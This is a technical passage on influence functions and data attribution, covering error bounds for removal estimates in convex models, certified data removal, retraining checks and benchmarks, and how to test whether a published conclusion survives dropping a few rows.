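They also tested facts that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, keeping only the cases that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each case, they ranked about 5 million training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version of the test sentence than an incorrect one. The score was the share of the top ten that had the target property.

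They compared three influence methods. GradSim compares gradients without correcting for curvature. TrackStar estimates the curvature from products of compressed gradients, and K-FAC uses a structured approximation of it. The baseline was BM25, a standard keyword search. The table gives results for the largest models, with accuracy before and after filtering.

| Property | Accuracy, full → filtered | Best influence score in top ten | Best influence method | BM25 compared with the best |
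|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% → 91.3% | 86% | K-FAC | lower |
| Question word order | 58.7% → 44.5% | up to 51% | K-FAC | about equal |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% → 54.0% | up to 51% | K-FAC | lower |
| Reflexives | 75.0% → 49.9% | 30% | K-FAC | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% → 15.1% | 35% | TrackStar | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% → 17.3% | 26% | TrackStar | lower |

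GradSim was consistently the weakest, so correcting for curvature seems to help. But keyword search found the right sentences every time for reflexives, where the best influence method scored only 30%. Keyword search scored low on facts partly because the test's correct and incorrect versions differ only in the answer, which made it favour any sentence that mentioned the answer. It did much better when the ranking used only the correct version.

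Filtering lowered accuracy on facts by only 3 to 4 percentage points, which left 52 usable facts for Common Corpus and 261 for Wikipedia. The models could apparently still get many of the other facts right from indirect evidence, so it is harder to say which sentences an attribution method should find.

Many of the sentences counted as misses were still related to the test case. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn which pronoun fits "The boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Less helpfully, about 22% were short fragments without a main verb, such as a place and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to scaling every gradient to unit length.

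Someone investigating a model's output usually has no matching incorrect sentence to compare it with. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave fairly similar results for facts, quantifiers and question word order, but the comparison was essential for reflexives and negative polarity items.

The study used one seed per corpus size and measured whether the methods retrieved relevant sentences, not whether they predicted the size of a change. Rankings can also depend on the implementation. In a smaller check with 16 queries per property, scores from one K-FAC implementation had Spearman correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with scores from two others. Yet the share of target sentences in that implementation's top ten was never more than 6 percentage points below the best, so quite different rankings can be about equally good at finding relevant data.

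## Checking an estimate without retraining

For a convex model, one pass over the retained data is enough to bound how far an estimate can be from the retrained parameters. The bound doesn't identify the source of an error, so it helps to check for a few common faults first. The same checks work for a frozen final layer if the question is only about refitting that layer.

### Looking for common faults

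The first check is whether the total training gradient, Σgᵢ + λθ̂, is much smaller than the gradient of the examples to be removed. If it isn't, the estimate omits the change that finishing the original training would have made, and using a Newton step instead doesn't help. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) point out in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* that in ridge regression, the gradient on the retained examples after a Newton step exactly equals the original training gradient. They fitted a ridge regression to predict depth in photographs from the frozen features of DINOv2, an image model. A privacy guarantee based on the Newton step was still worthless after 1,000 training steps and became competitive with their own method only after about 5,000. A small training gradient rules out this error but doesn't test how well the estimate captures the effect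 of the removal.

The next step is to check the linear solve. If v is the computed solution of Hv = Σgᵢ, with the sum over the removed examples, its error is at most the length of the mismatch Hv − Σgᵢ divided by the smallest curvature of H. For example, if the smallest curvature is 10, a mismatch below 0.01 keeps the error below 0.001. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar limit to decide when to stop conjugate gradients. This check detects an unfinished solve, but even an exact solution gives only the influence estimate, which may differ from the result of retraining.

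The next check is to look at the largest leverages among the removed examples, and at their sum if there are several. High values mean the influence estimate may be far too small, but the curvature of the remaining examples may still change a lot even when the values are low.

The last check compares the influence estimate with the Newton step. For one example in linear or binary logistic regression, this adds nothing beyond the leverage, which equals the relative gap between the two estimates. For a group, the comparison also captures how the removed examples overlap. A large gap is a clear warning, because at least one of the estimates must be wrong by at least half the gap.

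### Why agreement is not proof

A small gap between the two estimates is harder to interpret because both use the curvature of the retained examples at the original parameters. If retraining changes that curvature a lot, both can be wrong by nearly the same amount. In the intercept-only logistic regression with 2 positives in 1,000 examples, the two estimates for removing a positive were almost identical, but both underestimated the actual change by more than a quarter.

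Agreement means more under the conditions of Rubinstein and Hopkins' theorem for logistic regression with Gaussian features. Dividing their rates for a random group gives

Newton step's error / gap between the estimates ≈ √(kd)/(k + d)

This ratio is never above ½, and it is about 0.1 for removing one example from a model with 100 features, so in that case the gap accounts for most of the influence estimate's error. But the rates leave out constants and logarithms, and they don't cover cases with very rare labels like the one above.

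### The gradient at the estimate

A stronger check uses the fact that the retained objective has zero slope at the retrained parameters. Let F be that objective, meaning the total loss and penalty without the removed examples. Let θ₋ be its minimum and θ̃ the estimate. Suppose F is strongly convex with constant μ, so that it curves upwards by at least μ in every direction. Moving from θ₋ to θ̃, the slope in the direction of travel then rises by at least μ times the distance:

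∇F(θ̃)ᵀ(θ̃ − θ₋) ≥ μ‖θ̃ − θ₋‖²

The left side is at most ‖∇F(θ̃)‖ × ‖θ̃ − θ₋‖, because the slope in one direction can't exceed the length of the gradient. Dividing both sides by μ‖θ̃ − θ₋‖ gives

‖θ̃ − θ₋‖ ≤ ‖∇F(θ̃)‖/μ

The right-hand side can be computed without θ₋, in one pass over the retained data and with no Hessian, apart from whatever is needed to find μ. The bound holds regardless of how θ̃ was obtained, so it covers the combined error from unfinished training, an inaccurate solve, missing leverage corrections and changes in the retained curvature.

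A regression through the origin on x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and y = 1, 2, 3, 8 has a slope of 1.533. The influence estimate of the slope without the last point is 1.284. For the three retained points, Σx² and Σxy are both 14, so the retained gradient at the estimate is 14 × 1.284 − 14 = 3.982 (before rounding the slope). The curvature is 14 everywhere, so μ = 14 and the error bound is 3.982/14 = 0.284. The retrained slope is 1, so the bound equals the true error. The retained gradient is zero after the Newton step, which proves that the step is exact.

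The bound equals the error here because there is only one parameter and the curvature is constant. With more parameters, the bound is usually larger than the error.

### From parameters to a prediction

For a linear score xᵀθ, the error in the predicted score is at most the parameter bound times the length of x. At x = 2, the estimated slope predicts 2.569, with an error of at most 2 × 0.284 = 0.569. The retrained prediction must therefore lie between 2.000 and 3.138, and its actual value is 2.

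The original model predicts 3.067 at that point, so removal changes the prediction by between −1.067 and 0.071. The influence estimate of this change, −0.498, has the right sign, but the bound alone isn't enough to confirm the sign.

In logistic regression, it is best to work out the range in log-odds and then convert its ends to probabilities. If the estimated log-odds are 1.2 and the error is at most 0.3, the retrained probability is between 71% and 82%, so the removal can't change the predicted class. A convex loss also takes its largest possible value at one end of the range.

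Multiplying by the length of x assumes that the parameter error points in the worst direction for that input. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effect on a random Gaussian input is typically smaller by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of features. With 2,048 features, that factor is about 45. Relying on this would be risky in attribution, where people often ask about test inputs that resemble the removed examples.

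### When the smallest curvature is tiny

In linear regression, μ is λ plus the smallest curvature of the loss on the retained data. In logistic regression, confident predictions add almost no curvature, so λ is the only curvature guaranteed at every θ. When the penalty λ is small, the bound can be very large even if the estimate is accurate.

Suppose the data contribute a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and almost none in another, leaving only the penalty of λ = 0.01 there. If the retained gradient has length 0.1 and lies entirely in the first direction, the error is about 0.0001. The bound is 0.1/0.01 = 10, because it must cover the case where the whole gradient lies in the flattest direction.

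One way around this is to shrink the gradient by taking another Newton step from the estimate, using the retained data. Close to the minimum, each step roughly squares the error. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that, under local conditions on the curvature, the error after K steps is of order (k/n)^(2ᴷ), up to logarithmic factors. If k/n is 1%, (k/n)^(2ᴷ) is 10⁻⁴ after one step and 10⁻⁸ after two.

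Shang and colleagues used this approach in L2-regularised logistic regressions with 1,200 examples, 300 features and a penalty of only 0.1. They deleted 300 examples one after another, checking the retained gradient after every Newton step. They added privacy noise after each deletion and started the next from the noisy model, so each starting point was poor. At the last deletion, in the version with more noise, the average distance to the retrained parameters was 2.8 before the update, 0.12 after one Newton step and about 0.00002 at the end. In a separate test on data with much less even curvature, 14 of 3,000 deletions still failed the check after three steps and needed further training. Repeating Newton steps until the check passes is itself a fast way of retraining, but for a convex model of moderate size it may take only two or three steps.

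The other option is to replace λ with the smallest curvature near the estimate, a local condition like the one Rubinstein and Hopkins use. This works even for the unpenalised intercept-only model with 2 positives in 10 examples, where no positive lower bound μ on the curvature holds everywhere. After removing one positive, the Newton step puts the log-odds at −1.942, where the gradient on the retained examples is 0.129. The curvature within 0.2 of that point is at least 0.846, and dividing the gradient by this curvature gives 0.152. Because 0.152 is less than 0.2, the minimum must lie within 0.152 of the estimate. The true distance is 0.138. If the result had been larger than the region's radius, the check would have been inconclusive, and one would have to try another radius or take another step.

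### Certified data removal

The same gradient can help show that a model no longer reveals anything about deleted data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for doing this in linear models with an L2 penalty. The method aims to make the updated model indistinguishable from one trained without the deleted examples. Formally, for any set of possible models, the probabilities that updating and retraining produce a model in that set may differ by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ.

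A small parameter error isn't enough for this. If only the deleted example had a certain feature, even a tiny leftover weight on that feature would reveal that the example was once in the data. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random linear term to the training loss. When someone asks for a deletion, they take a Newton step and add a bound on the remaining retained gradient to a running total. The random term can hide a total of up to

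σε/√(2 log(1.5/δ))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, this is 0.23σ. Once the total exceeds this budget, the model has to be retrained, so a tighter bound allows more deletions. In linear regression the Newton step leaves no gradient, so no noise is needed.

Guo and colleagues compared two bounds with the true gradient norm for logistic regression. The worst-case bound holds for any data with inputs of length at most 1. They scale the penalty with the number of examples, so if m examples remain after one deletion and the total penalty on them has strength λ, this bound is m/λ². With m = 10,000 and λ = 10, it is 100. The gradient norm on the remaining examples is at most 2 even before the Newton step, so the bound is useless in this case.

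The data-dependent bound uses the actual Newton step v and the matrix X of retained inputs:

¼ × ‖X‖ × ‖v‖ × ‖Xv‖

Here ‖X‖ is the most that X can stretch a vector of length 1. The bound limits how much the retained examples' curvature can change along the step. For distinguishing handwritten 3s from 8s, this bound was several orders of magnitude lower than the worst-case bound and allowed several orders of magnitude more deletions. The true gradient norm was much lower still.

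The privacy proof assumes a bound that doesn't depend on the random term, so the measured gradient can't simply replace that bound. Someone who only wants to check an estimate's accuracy doesn't need such a bound and can use the measured gradient directly.

Guo and colleagues also tested linear classifiers on features from deep networks:

| Data | Features | Time per removal | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
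| MNIST, 3 or 8 | pixels | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
| LSUN scenes | network trained on public images | 0.48 s | 124 s |
| SST film reviews | language model trained on public text | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
| SVHN house numbers | network trained with differential privacy | 0.27 s | 1.5 hours |

On LSUN, the model could support more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining, but its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. Guo and colleagues call the drop small, though many users would probably notice it.

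The house-number test used an extractor trained with differential privacy on the same private data as the final layer. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit the effect of any one example, and the extractor's ε adds to the final layer's. At a total ε of about 0.1, this combination reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

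### Tighter bounds in later work

Worst-case bounds can depend even more strongly on the penalty λ in other settings. *Certified Graph Unlearning* (2022), which covers models trained on networks of linked items, has worst-case bounds with a factor of 1/λ⁴ and also uses data-dependent bounds.

When the number of parameters d is comparable to the number of training examples n, a worst-case bound over all possible datasets may be infinite. Zou and colleagues replaced it with a bound that holds for nearly all datasets drawn from a Gaussian model. For a single deletion, the distance to the retrained parameters is at most about 1/√n after one Newton step and 1/n after two, ignoring logarithmic factors. They concluded that one step wasn't enough, because hiding its error required adding so much noise that predictions became less accurate.

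Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, reached the opposite conclusion using Gaussian noise and a definition of indistinguishability suited to it. They attribute the disagreement to the earlier privacy definition, which required too much noise. The disagreement therefore has little bearing on attribution, where nobody adds noise to the estimate.

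The noise can also depend on which example is being deleted. Benarroch and colleagues adjusted it this way for a different removal method, which fine-tunes the model on the retained data with noisy gradient steps. In their depth-prediction task, the median example needed one eleventh of the noise required by a uniform level that covers every training example.

### Why the bound does not extend to a whole network

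Without convexity, a zero gradient at the estimate doesn't guarantee that it matches the retrained model. For example, (θ² − 1)² has minima at −1 and 1. If the estimate is 1 and retraining ends at −1, the gradient at the estimate is zero but the error is 2. The same can happen in a deep network, where the gradient is also small in flat regions and near saddle points.

Damping doesn't fix this, and using its strength as μ would be a mistake. Even damping strong enough to cancel all the negative curvature gives a valid bound only for the damped objective, not for ordinary retraining.

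Some removal methods for deep networks add regularisation to make the loss convex near the trained weights, according to *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026). Local convexity can guarantee that there is a minimum near the estimate, but not that retraining would end there. Rubinstein and Hopkins' theorem guarantees no more than this for a non-convex loss. Guo and colleagues list non-convex losses as unsupported and suggest that a proof might have to show that the model stays in its current minimum after the removal.

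The retained gradient can still help detect a bad estimate for a deep network. If it is larger at the estimated weights than at the original ones, the quadratic approximation is probably inaccurate over that distance. A small gradient is much weaker evidence that the estimate is good, because with a million training examples, the average retained gradient may be tiny even at the original weights.

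## Checking by retraining, and how much checking each use needs

The most direct way to check an influence estimate is to remove the examples, retrain, and compare the actual change with the estimate. Retraining a linear or logistic model is so fast that the hard part is choosing what to remove. A deep network takes far longer to retrain, and the result also depends on the random seed.

### Designing the test

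The result of a retraining test applies only to the retraining procedure used, so one has to decide how much of the pipeline to rerun. On their chemical and disease data, Koh and colleagues used the full training set to choose 328 features, then kept those features in every retraining. They acknowledge that removing a group of training examples could have changed which features were chosen. If the real procedure would select features or tune λ again, the test should do so too.

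The check also needs several test examples, because accuracy can vary a lot between them. Koh and colleagues used three random ones and the three with the highest loss, which covered typical predictions as well as the errors a developer might want to explain.

The removals should come from the whole range of scores. A set of 60 single examples could contain:

- the 10 with the most positive estimates and the 10 with the most negative
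- 20 from the middle of the ranking
- 15 chosen at random
- the 5 with the highest leverage

A retraining check can include the top-scored examples because people are most likely to act on them. It can also include middle-scored and random examples, to test whether a small estimate means a small effect, and high-leverage examples, for which a small estimate is most likely to be wrong. The same scheme works for groups of examples, preferably of similar size.

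For a convex model, the refit can start from the old parameters. Rubinstein and Hopkins note that repeated Newton steps on the retained data often lead to the true refit. Each step recomputes the gradient and curvature at the latest parameters. If a step raises the objective on the retained data, halving the step usually helps. The refit can stop when the gradient on the retained data is negligible. In the intercept-only regression with 2 positives in 10, three steps give the change in log-odds correct to three decimals.

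The results go on a plot, with the actual effect on the horizontal axis. Suppose six removals change a test loss as follows:

| Removed example | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Top positive | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Top negative | −0.24 | −0.40 |
| Middle | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Middle | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Random | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The Spearman correlation is 1, because the estimates put all six removals in the right order. But the slope is only 0.60, the median relative error is 30%, and one of the six estimates has the wrong sign.

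Each of the other measures also has a weakness. The two largest effects almost completely determine the slope. The relative error is 200% for the last example, although an error of 0.02 would hardly matter. It therefore helps to report the error separately for each part of the score range and to compare signs only for effects large enough to matter.

### Separating the effect from the seed

With a deep network, retraining on exactly the same data with a new seed already changes the prediction. Suppose the loss on a test example has a standard deviation of s between seeds. If we train m networks with a training example and m without it, the difference between the two average losses has a standard error of s√(2/m). For an effect of size e to be twice its standard error, we need

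m = 8s²/e²

With s = 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, that means training 200 networks with the example and 200 without it. The networks trained on all the data can serve as the comparison for every removal, but each removal needs a new set of networks trained without that example.

Removing a group is often the only practical option. If ten examples each have an effect of 0.01 and the effects add up, the group's effect is 0.1 and m falls to 2, although estimating s takes more runs than that. The result is evidence about the group's total effect, and errors in the individual estimates may cancel in that total, so good agreement for groups doesn't show that the estimates for single examples are accurate.

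Starting each retraining from the trained weights saves time but requires a control run with the same extra training and nothing removed.

Seed noise also distorts the plot. If the noise left after averaging has the same variance as the true effects, even perfect estimates have an expected slope of about 0.5 and a Pearson correlation of about 0.71. Putting the estimates on the horizontal axis fixes the slope, because vertical noise doesn't bias it. A slope above 1 then means the estimates are too small. The correlation stays low either way, so one should compare it with the highest value the noise allows.

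### How a test can mislead

Testing only the examples with the highest scores misses any important example with a low score. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case, with 1,000 simulated points around a line with a slope of −1 and one added point at x = y = 1,000,000. The fitted slope was almost 1, and removing the outlier changed it to almost −1. But the outlier's leverage was so close to 1 that its estimated influence was almost zero, and other points had larger estimates. A test of the top scores would never remove the outlier, and a random sample of 20 points would include it only 2% of the time. The outlier would be easy to find by ranking the points by leverage, because its leverage is the highest.

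Pooling test examples can make useless estimates look good. Suppose that removing three groups raises the loss on test example A by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the estimates are 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. For test example B, all the numbers are a tenth as large. The estimates rank the groups in reverse order for both test examples, yet the Pearson correlation over all six points is 0.97, only because A's loss changes more than B's. Computing the correlation for each test example and then averaging avoids this.

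Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. To get an approximate 95% interval for a Pearson correlation r from m removals, one converts r to

z = ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r))

then adds and subtracts 1.96/√(m − 3), and converts both ends back. For a correlation of 0.80:

| Removals | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

Thirty removals are too few to distinguish a mediocre method from a very good one. The confidence interval assumes independent removals and roughly normal data, so overlapping groups or a few very large effects make the real uncertainty larger. Counts of correct signs are no more precise. If 27 of 30 signs are right, the true rate could be from about 74% to 97%.

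These numbers apply to each part of the score range separately. If a test deliberately includes many top-scored examples, its overall correlation reflects the test set-up, not the dataset. Checking how accurate the middle of the ranking is requires enough removals from the middle.

### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues proposed a standardised retraining test, the linear datamodeling score, which uses random subsets instead of chosen removals:

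1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, each containing the same share of the examples, for example half.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its outputs on the test examples.
3. For one test example, predict each model's output by adding up the attribution scores of the training examples in its subset.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs.
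5. Do the same for the other test examples and average the correlations.

If the scores estimate the change after removal, adding up the estimates for the examples that were left *out* gives the same ranking. Park and colleagues find that 100 to 500 models are enough in practice. The same models can be reused for every test example and every attribution method, which makes the score convenient for comparing methods.

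Park and colleagues prefer checking by retraining to looking at the top-ranked training images, which is subjective, since two images can look alike even when one has little influence on the model's output for the other. They say influence estimates are accurate for linear models. But on a ResNet trained on photographs and a BERT model trained on a language task, influence methods scored well below their own method, TRAK.

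The score avoids pooling and doesn't favour top-scored examples, but it uses only ranks, so estimates that are all ten times too small can still get a perfect score. It also hardly tests whether a method can predict the effect of deleting a whole group of near-copies. If a dataset has ten near-copies of an image, a random half leaves out all ten only about once in a thousand times. An average score of 0.5 could mean 0.5 for every test example, or 0.9 for half of them and 0.1 for the rest. For networks, seed noise keeps even a perfect method's score below 1 unless each subset gets several training runs.

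With enough retrained models, influence functions become unnecessary. Ilyas and colleagues fit regressions, called datamodels, that predict a model's output from which examples were in its training subset. Datamodels do very well on the score, but fitting them can take tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models.

### Reviewing labels

When a person will review every flagged example, the estimates only have to put enough mislabeled examples near the top of the list. Koh and Liang's spam experiment and Bae and colleagues' random-label test both support this use, even though the random-label test used a deep network whose estimates agreed poorly with retraining.

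The check requires no retraining. A reviewer can read the top 100 examples mixed with 100 random ones, without knowing which are which. If the top 100 contain 25 wrong labels and the random 100 contain 3, the list is useful, even if the sizes of the estimates are inaccurate. Adding the 100 examples with the highest training loss is also worthwhile, because the loss is already available and sometimes works just as well.

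This check can't show how many wrong labels are missing from the list. To find out, one can change some correct labels on purpose, refit the model and see how many of those examples reach the top of the list. For a convex model with high-leverage examples, the corrected estimate is the better choice.

### Explaining one prediction

The accuracy of influence estimates varied widely between test images in the 2020 fragility study, so good results on other predictions are only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate for the prediction being explained.

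A better check tests the explanation itself. If it names five training emails as the reason a message went to the spam folder, one can remove all five together, refit, and compare the actual change in the message's score with the estimated change. Repeating the test with five random spam emails instead shows whether the named ones matter more than random ones. This takes two refits for a convex model, or two sets of runs over several seeds for a network.

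If removing the five emails barely changes the prediction, the explanation may still be partly right, because near-copies of them could be keeping it the same. Removing those copies too would show whether this is the reason.

### Estimating cross-validation error

Cross-validation needs an accurate average, so errors for individual examples matter less if they cancel out. But many of the errors in plain influence estimates are in the same direction. Koh and colleagues found that these estimates usually understate how much the loss on removed examples rises, which makes the estimated cross-validation error too low. They say this is the cause of a downward bias that others had observed but not explained.

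They recommend the Newton step instead, which takes about as much computation for this purpose and was more accurate in their experiments. To check it, one can refit the model 50 times, leaving out one random example each time, and compare the average loss on the left-out examples with the estimated average. Random examples suit this check because the target is an average over the whole dataset. For a deep network, cross-validation with five or ten folds is simpler and doesn't depend on these approximations.

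### Crediting data sources

Influence estimates can rank data sources well, but Koh and colleagues found that a source's influence may not reflect its quality. In their chemical and disease data, labelling rules that covered more examples had more influence, but more precise rules did not. Each rule assigned only one kind of label, so removing a rule that covered many examples changed the class balance, which helped the model on one class and hurt it on the other.

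In MultiNLI, the number of examples a crowdworker wrote didn't predict that worker's influence. Workers also tended to help on some genres of text and hurt on others, so their credit depends on the genres in the test set. Koh and colleagues retrained without the 35,000 examples written by the most prolific worker. They write that these examples lowered performance on many genres, but also that removing them made overall performance worse, and the two claims are hard to reconcile. A payment scheme would first have to establish whether a worker's examples helped or hurt.

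If money depends on the answer, it makes sense to retrain once without each source. The sources in these two datasets are 28 rules and 380 workers, so retraining for each one is feasible with logistic regression.

Retraining doesn't solve the problem of overlapping data. If two suppliers provide the same data, removing either one changes little, so both get almost no credit, even if removing both would make the model much worse. Shapley values address this by averaging the effect of adding a source over every possible order of adding them. Koh and colleagues mention that influence functions can help approximate Shapley values, but an approximation that adds up individual estimates would have the same problem.

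### Deleting data on request

A person who asks a company to delete their data wants the model to keep no trace of it. An influence-function update doesn't guarantee that, even if its parameter error is small and it has passed a retraining test on other people's data. The safe choice is therefore to retrain without that person's data, including the feature extractor if it also trained on the data. Certified removal is an alternative for some convex models.

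### Claiming that a conclusion survives the loss of a few examples

In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) test published findings by searching for influential rows. They choose a quantity that would overturn the conclusion if it crossed zero, such as a coefficient or one end of its confidence interval. They then estimate how removing each row would change that quantity, and select the rows whose removal would move it furthest towards zero, up to a chosen share of the data such as 1%. Finally, they delete those rows and refit the model.

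If refitting the model without the selected rows changes the sign, it shows conclusively that removing a small set of rows can do so, regardless of how accurate the influence estimates were.

In a study of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households, business profits were 4.55 dollars per fortnight lower among households offered loans, with a standard error of 5.88. One household had an influence estimate of +4.95, so removing it should have changed the effect to +0.40. Refitting without that household gave 0.4. Removing 15 households gave an effect of 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, which is statistically significant and in the opposite direction from the original estimate.

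The original result was not significant, so its sign was already uncertain. The Oregon Medicaid study is a harder test because most of its results had p-values well below 0.01. It compared people who won a lottery for public health insurance with people who didn't. The table shows how many of the roughly 23,000 survey respondents Broderick and colleagues had to drop to reverse the sign of some effects.

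| Outcome | Effect of winning (standard error) | People dropped | Effect after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health good or better | 0.039 (0.008) | 286 (1.22%) | −0.004 |
| Health not poor | 0.029 (0.005) | 156 (0.67%) | −0.001 |
| Days of good mental health, out of 30 | 0.603 (0.184) | 124 (0.57%) | −0.027 |
| Not depressed | 0.023 (0.007) | 123 (0.53%) | −0.001 |

For one of the other outcomes, dropping 11 people made the effect non-significant. Across seven outcomes, two ways of estimating the effect and three kinds of change, the refit produced the intended change in 40 of 42 cases. The two failures were attempts to produce a significant effect with the opposite sign. Both reversed the sign but fell just short of significance.

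#### Why large samples can still be fragile

Broderick and colleagues explain how precise results can be so sensitive. The largest estimated change from dropping a share α of the data is

noise × shape

The noise is √N times the standard error, where N is the number of rows. The shape depends on α and on the distribution of the influence estimates. For α = 1%, the shape is about 0.027 if that distribution is normal, and it can never exceed 0.1.

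Dividing by the standard error shows that dropping a share α of the rows can reverse the sign if the effect, measured in standard errors, is smaller than √N × shape. With 20,000 rows and normally distributed estimates, dropping 1% of the rows can reverse any effect below about 3.8 standard errors. With a million rows, the limit is about 27. Collecting more data reduces the standard error but doesn't protect the result against losing a fixed share of the rows.

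This kind of fragility doesn't mean that the model is wrong or that the data contain errors, and removing outliers doesn't always prevent it. In a study of cash transfers in Mexico, the researchers had trimmed extreme values among the households that were not poor, but the results for those households were still much more sensitive than the results for poor households. Broderick and colleagues suggest treating a fragile result as less likely to apply to a somewhat different population, rather than discarding it.

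#### When the search finds nothing

Even if the refit doesn't overturn the conclusion, removing a different set of rows might. Huang and colleagues found this in regressions on real data. Among 65,539 mouse brain cells, the activity of one gene rose with the activity of another, with a slope of 0.536. Removing 172 cells, or 0.26%, changed the slope to −0.003. But when they removed the top 1% of cells ranked by influence estimate and refitted, the slope stayed positive. Ranking the cells by the exact effect of removing each one alone also failed to reverse the slope's sign.

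The same happened in a sample of 340 house sales, thinned so that three houses made up about 1% of the data. The price rose by $208 per square foot of swimming pool. Removing three houses reversed the sign, but neither way of sorting found those three.

In both cases, a few rows with high leverage hid each other's effects. Huang and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation that combined 1,000 points near x = 0 with 10 near x = 25. The slope was negative within each cluster but positive overall. Removing the 10 distant points changed the overall slope from 0.52 to −0.99, but both ways of sorting selected a mixture of points from the two clusters.

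A greedy search that removes the row with the largest exact effect, refits and repeats worked in every reported test. Choosing each row by its influence estimate instead failed in the test with a single extreme outlier. The exact version took 76 seconds on 75,000 rows and 50 features, while sorting took less than a tenth of a second. Waiting 76 seconds is reasonable when checking a published conclusion, but the number of refits grows with the number of rows one is willing to drop.

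Even the greedy search can't prove that a conclusion is robust. Huang and colleagues describe artificial datasets on which it fails, although they found no realistic ones. A proof would have to show that removing *any* small set of rows leaves the conclusion unchanged. Some algorithms for linear regression do this by calculating a lower bound on the number of rows that must be removed to change the conclusion. Without such a bound, one can claim only that a particular search found no harmful set up to a certain size. It is also worth plotting leverages and residuals, since the rows that caused the failures stood out clearly in such plots.

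### Matching the check to the use

The table has a row for each use and a column for each setting in which people compute the estimates. Low leverage means no example has a leverage above about 0.05. A frozen final layer belongs in one of the first two columns if its extractor was trained on other data, and in the last column if the layer and the extractor were trained on the same examples.

| Use | Convex model, low leverage | Convex model, high leverage | Deep network |
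|---|---|---|---|
| Finding wrong labels for review | Use as it is | Use the corrected estimate | Check on a sample |
| Explaining one prediction | Use as it is | Use the corrected estimate | Retrain |
| Estimating cross-validation error | Use the corrected estimate | Use the corrected estimate | Retrain |
| Crediting data sources | Check on a sample | Retrain | Retrain |
| Deleting data on request | Retrain | Retrain | Retrain |
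| Claiming a conclusion is robust | Retrain | Retrain | Retrain |

The corrected estimate is the Newton step for one example. "Check on a sample" means testing the estimates by retraining after removals of the kind in question or, for wrong labels, by reviewing examples blind. "Retrain" means using the estimates only to decide what to remove, then refitting the model and reporting that result.

Rare labels and explanations that depend on several similar examples are exceptions. Both need a refit, even when every leverage is low.

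#### 20,000 examples and 127 features

These are the dimensions of the hospital readmission data that Koh and colleagues used. The average leverage is at most 127/20,000, or 0.6%, so most patients belong in the first column. The plain estimate should be accurate enough for reviewing labels or for explaining a prediction by pointing to a single patient.

But the average doesn't reflect rare features. Koh and Liang's version of these data had only 24 children under ten. If the indicator for being a child is 0 or 1, those children contribute at most 24 × 0.25 = 6 to the curvature for its coefficient. Koh and colleagues used a penalty of λ = 4.4, so the children could account for up to 58% of that coefficient's total curvature, and the estimated effect of removing all of them could be far too small. For groups in general, the Newton step was also less accurate on these data than on the other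 datasets they checked, so crediting hospitals or clinics would require at least a sample of refits.

Refitting is fast enough at this size to compute the exact effect of removing any one patient. One Newton step takes about 320 million multiplications. At 100 billion multiplications per second and five steps per refit, refitting without each patient in turn would take about five minutes.

#### 1,800 examples and 2,048 features

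These are the dimensions of the photographs of dogs and fish. There are more features than examples, so with a weak penalty almost every leverage could be close to 1. The model belongs in the second column unless the leverages at the chosen λ are low. Its accuracy is above 98%, so it probably predicts many examples confidently, and those examples contribute little curvature. The photographs with high leverage are then likely to be the ones the model is uncertain about, which are also the ones a developer would want to investigate.

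The corrected estimate is a good default for finding wrong labels and estimating cross-validation error. At the same speed as before, refitting without each of the 1,800 photographs in turn would take about a quarter of an hour. The estimates save more time in a search through many possible groups, and a refit can then confirm the chosen group.

All of this concerns only the final layer. The photographs come from ImageNet, and the features come from Inception v3, whose standard weights also come from training on ImageNet. If the extractor trained on some of the same photographs, even an exact refit of the final layer leaves out part of their effect. We would have to retrain the extractor too to find out what the whole system would have done without them, so that question belongs in the last column.
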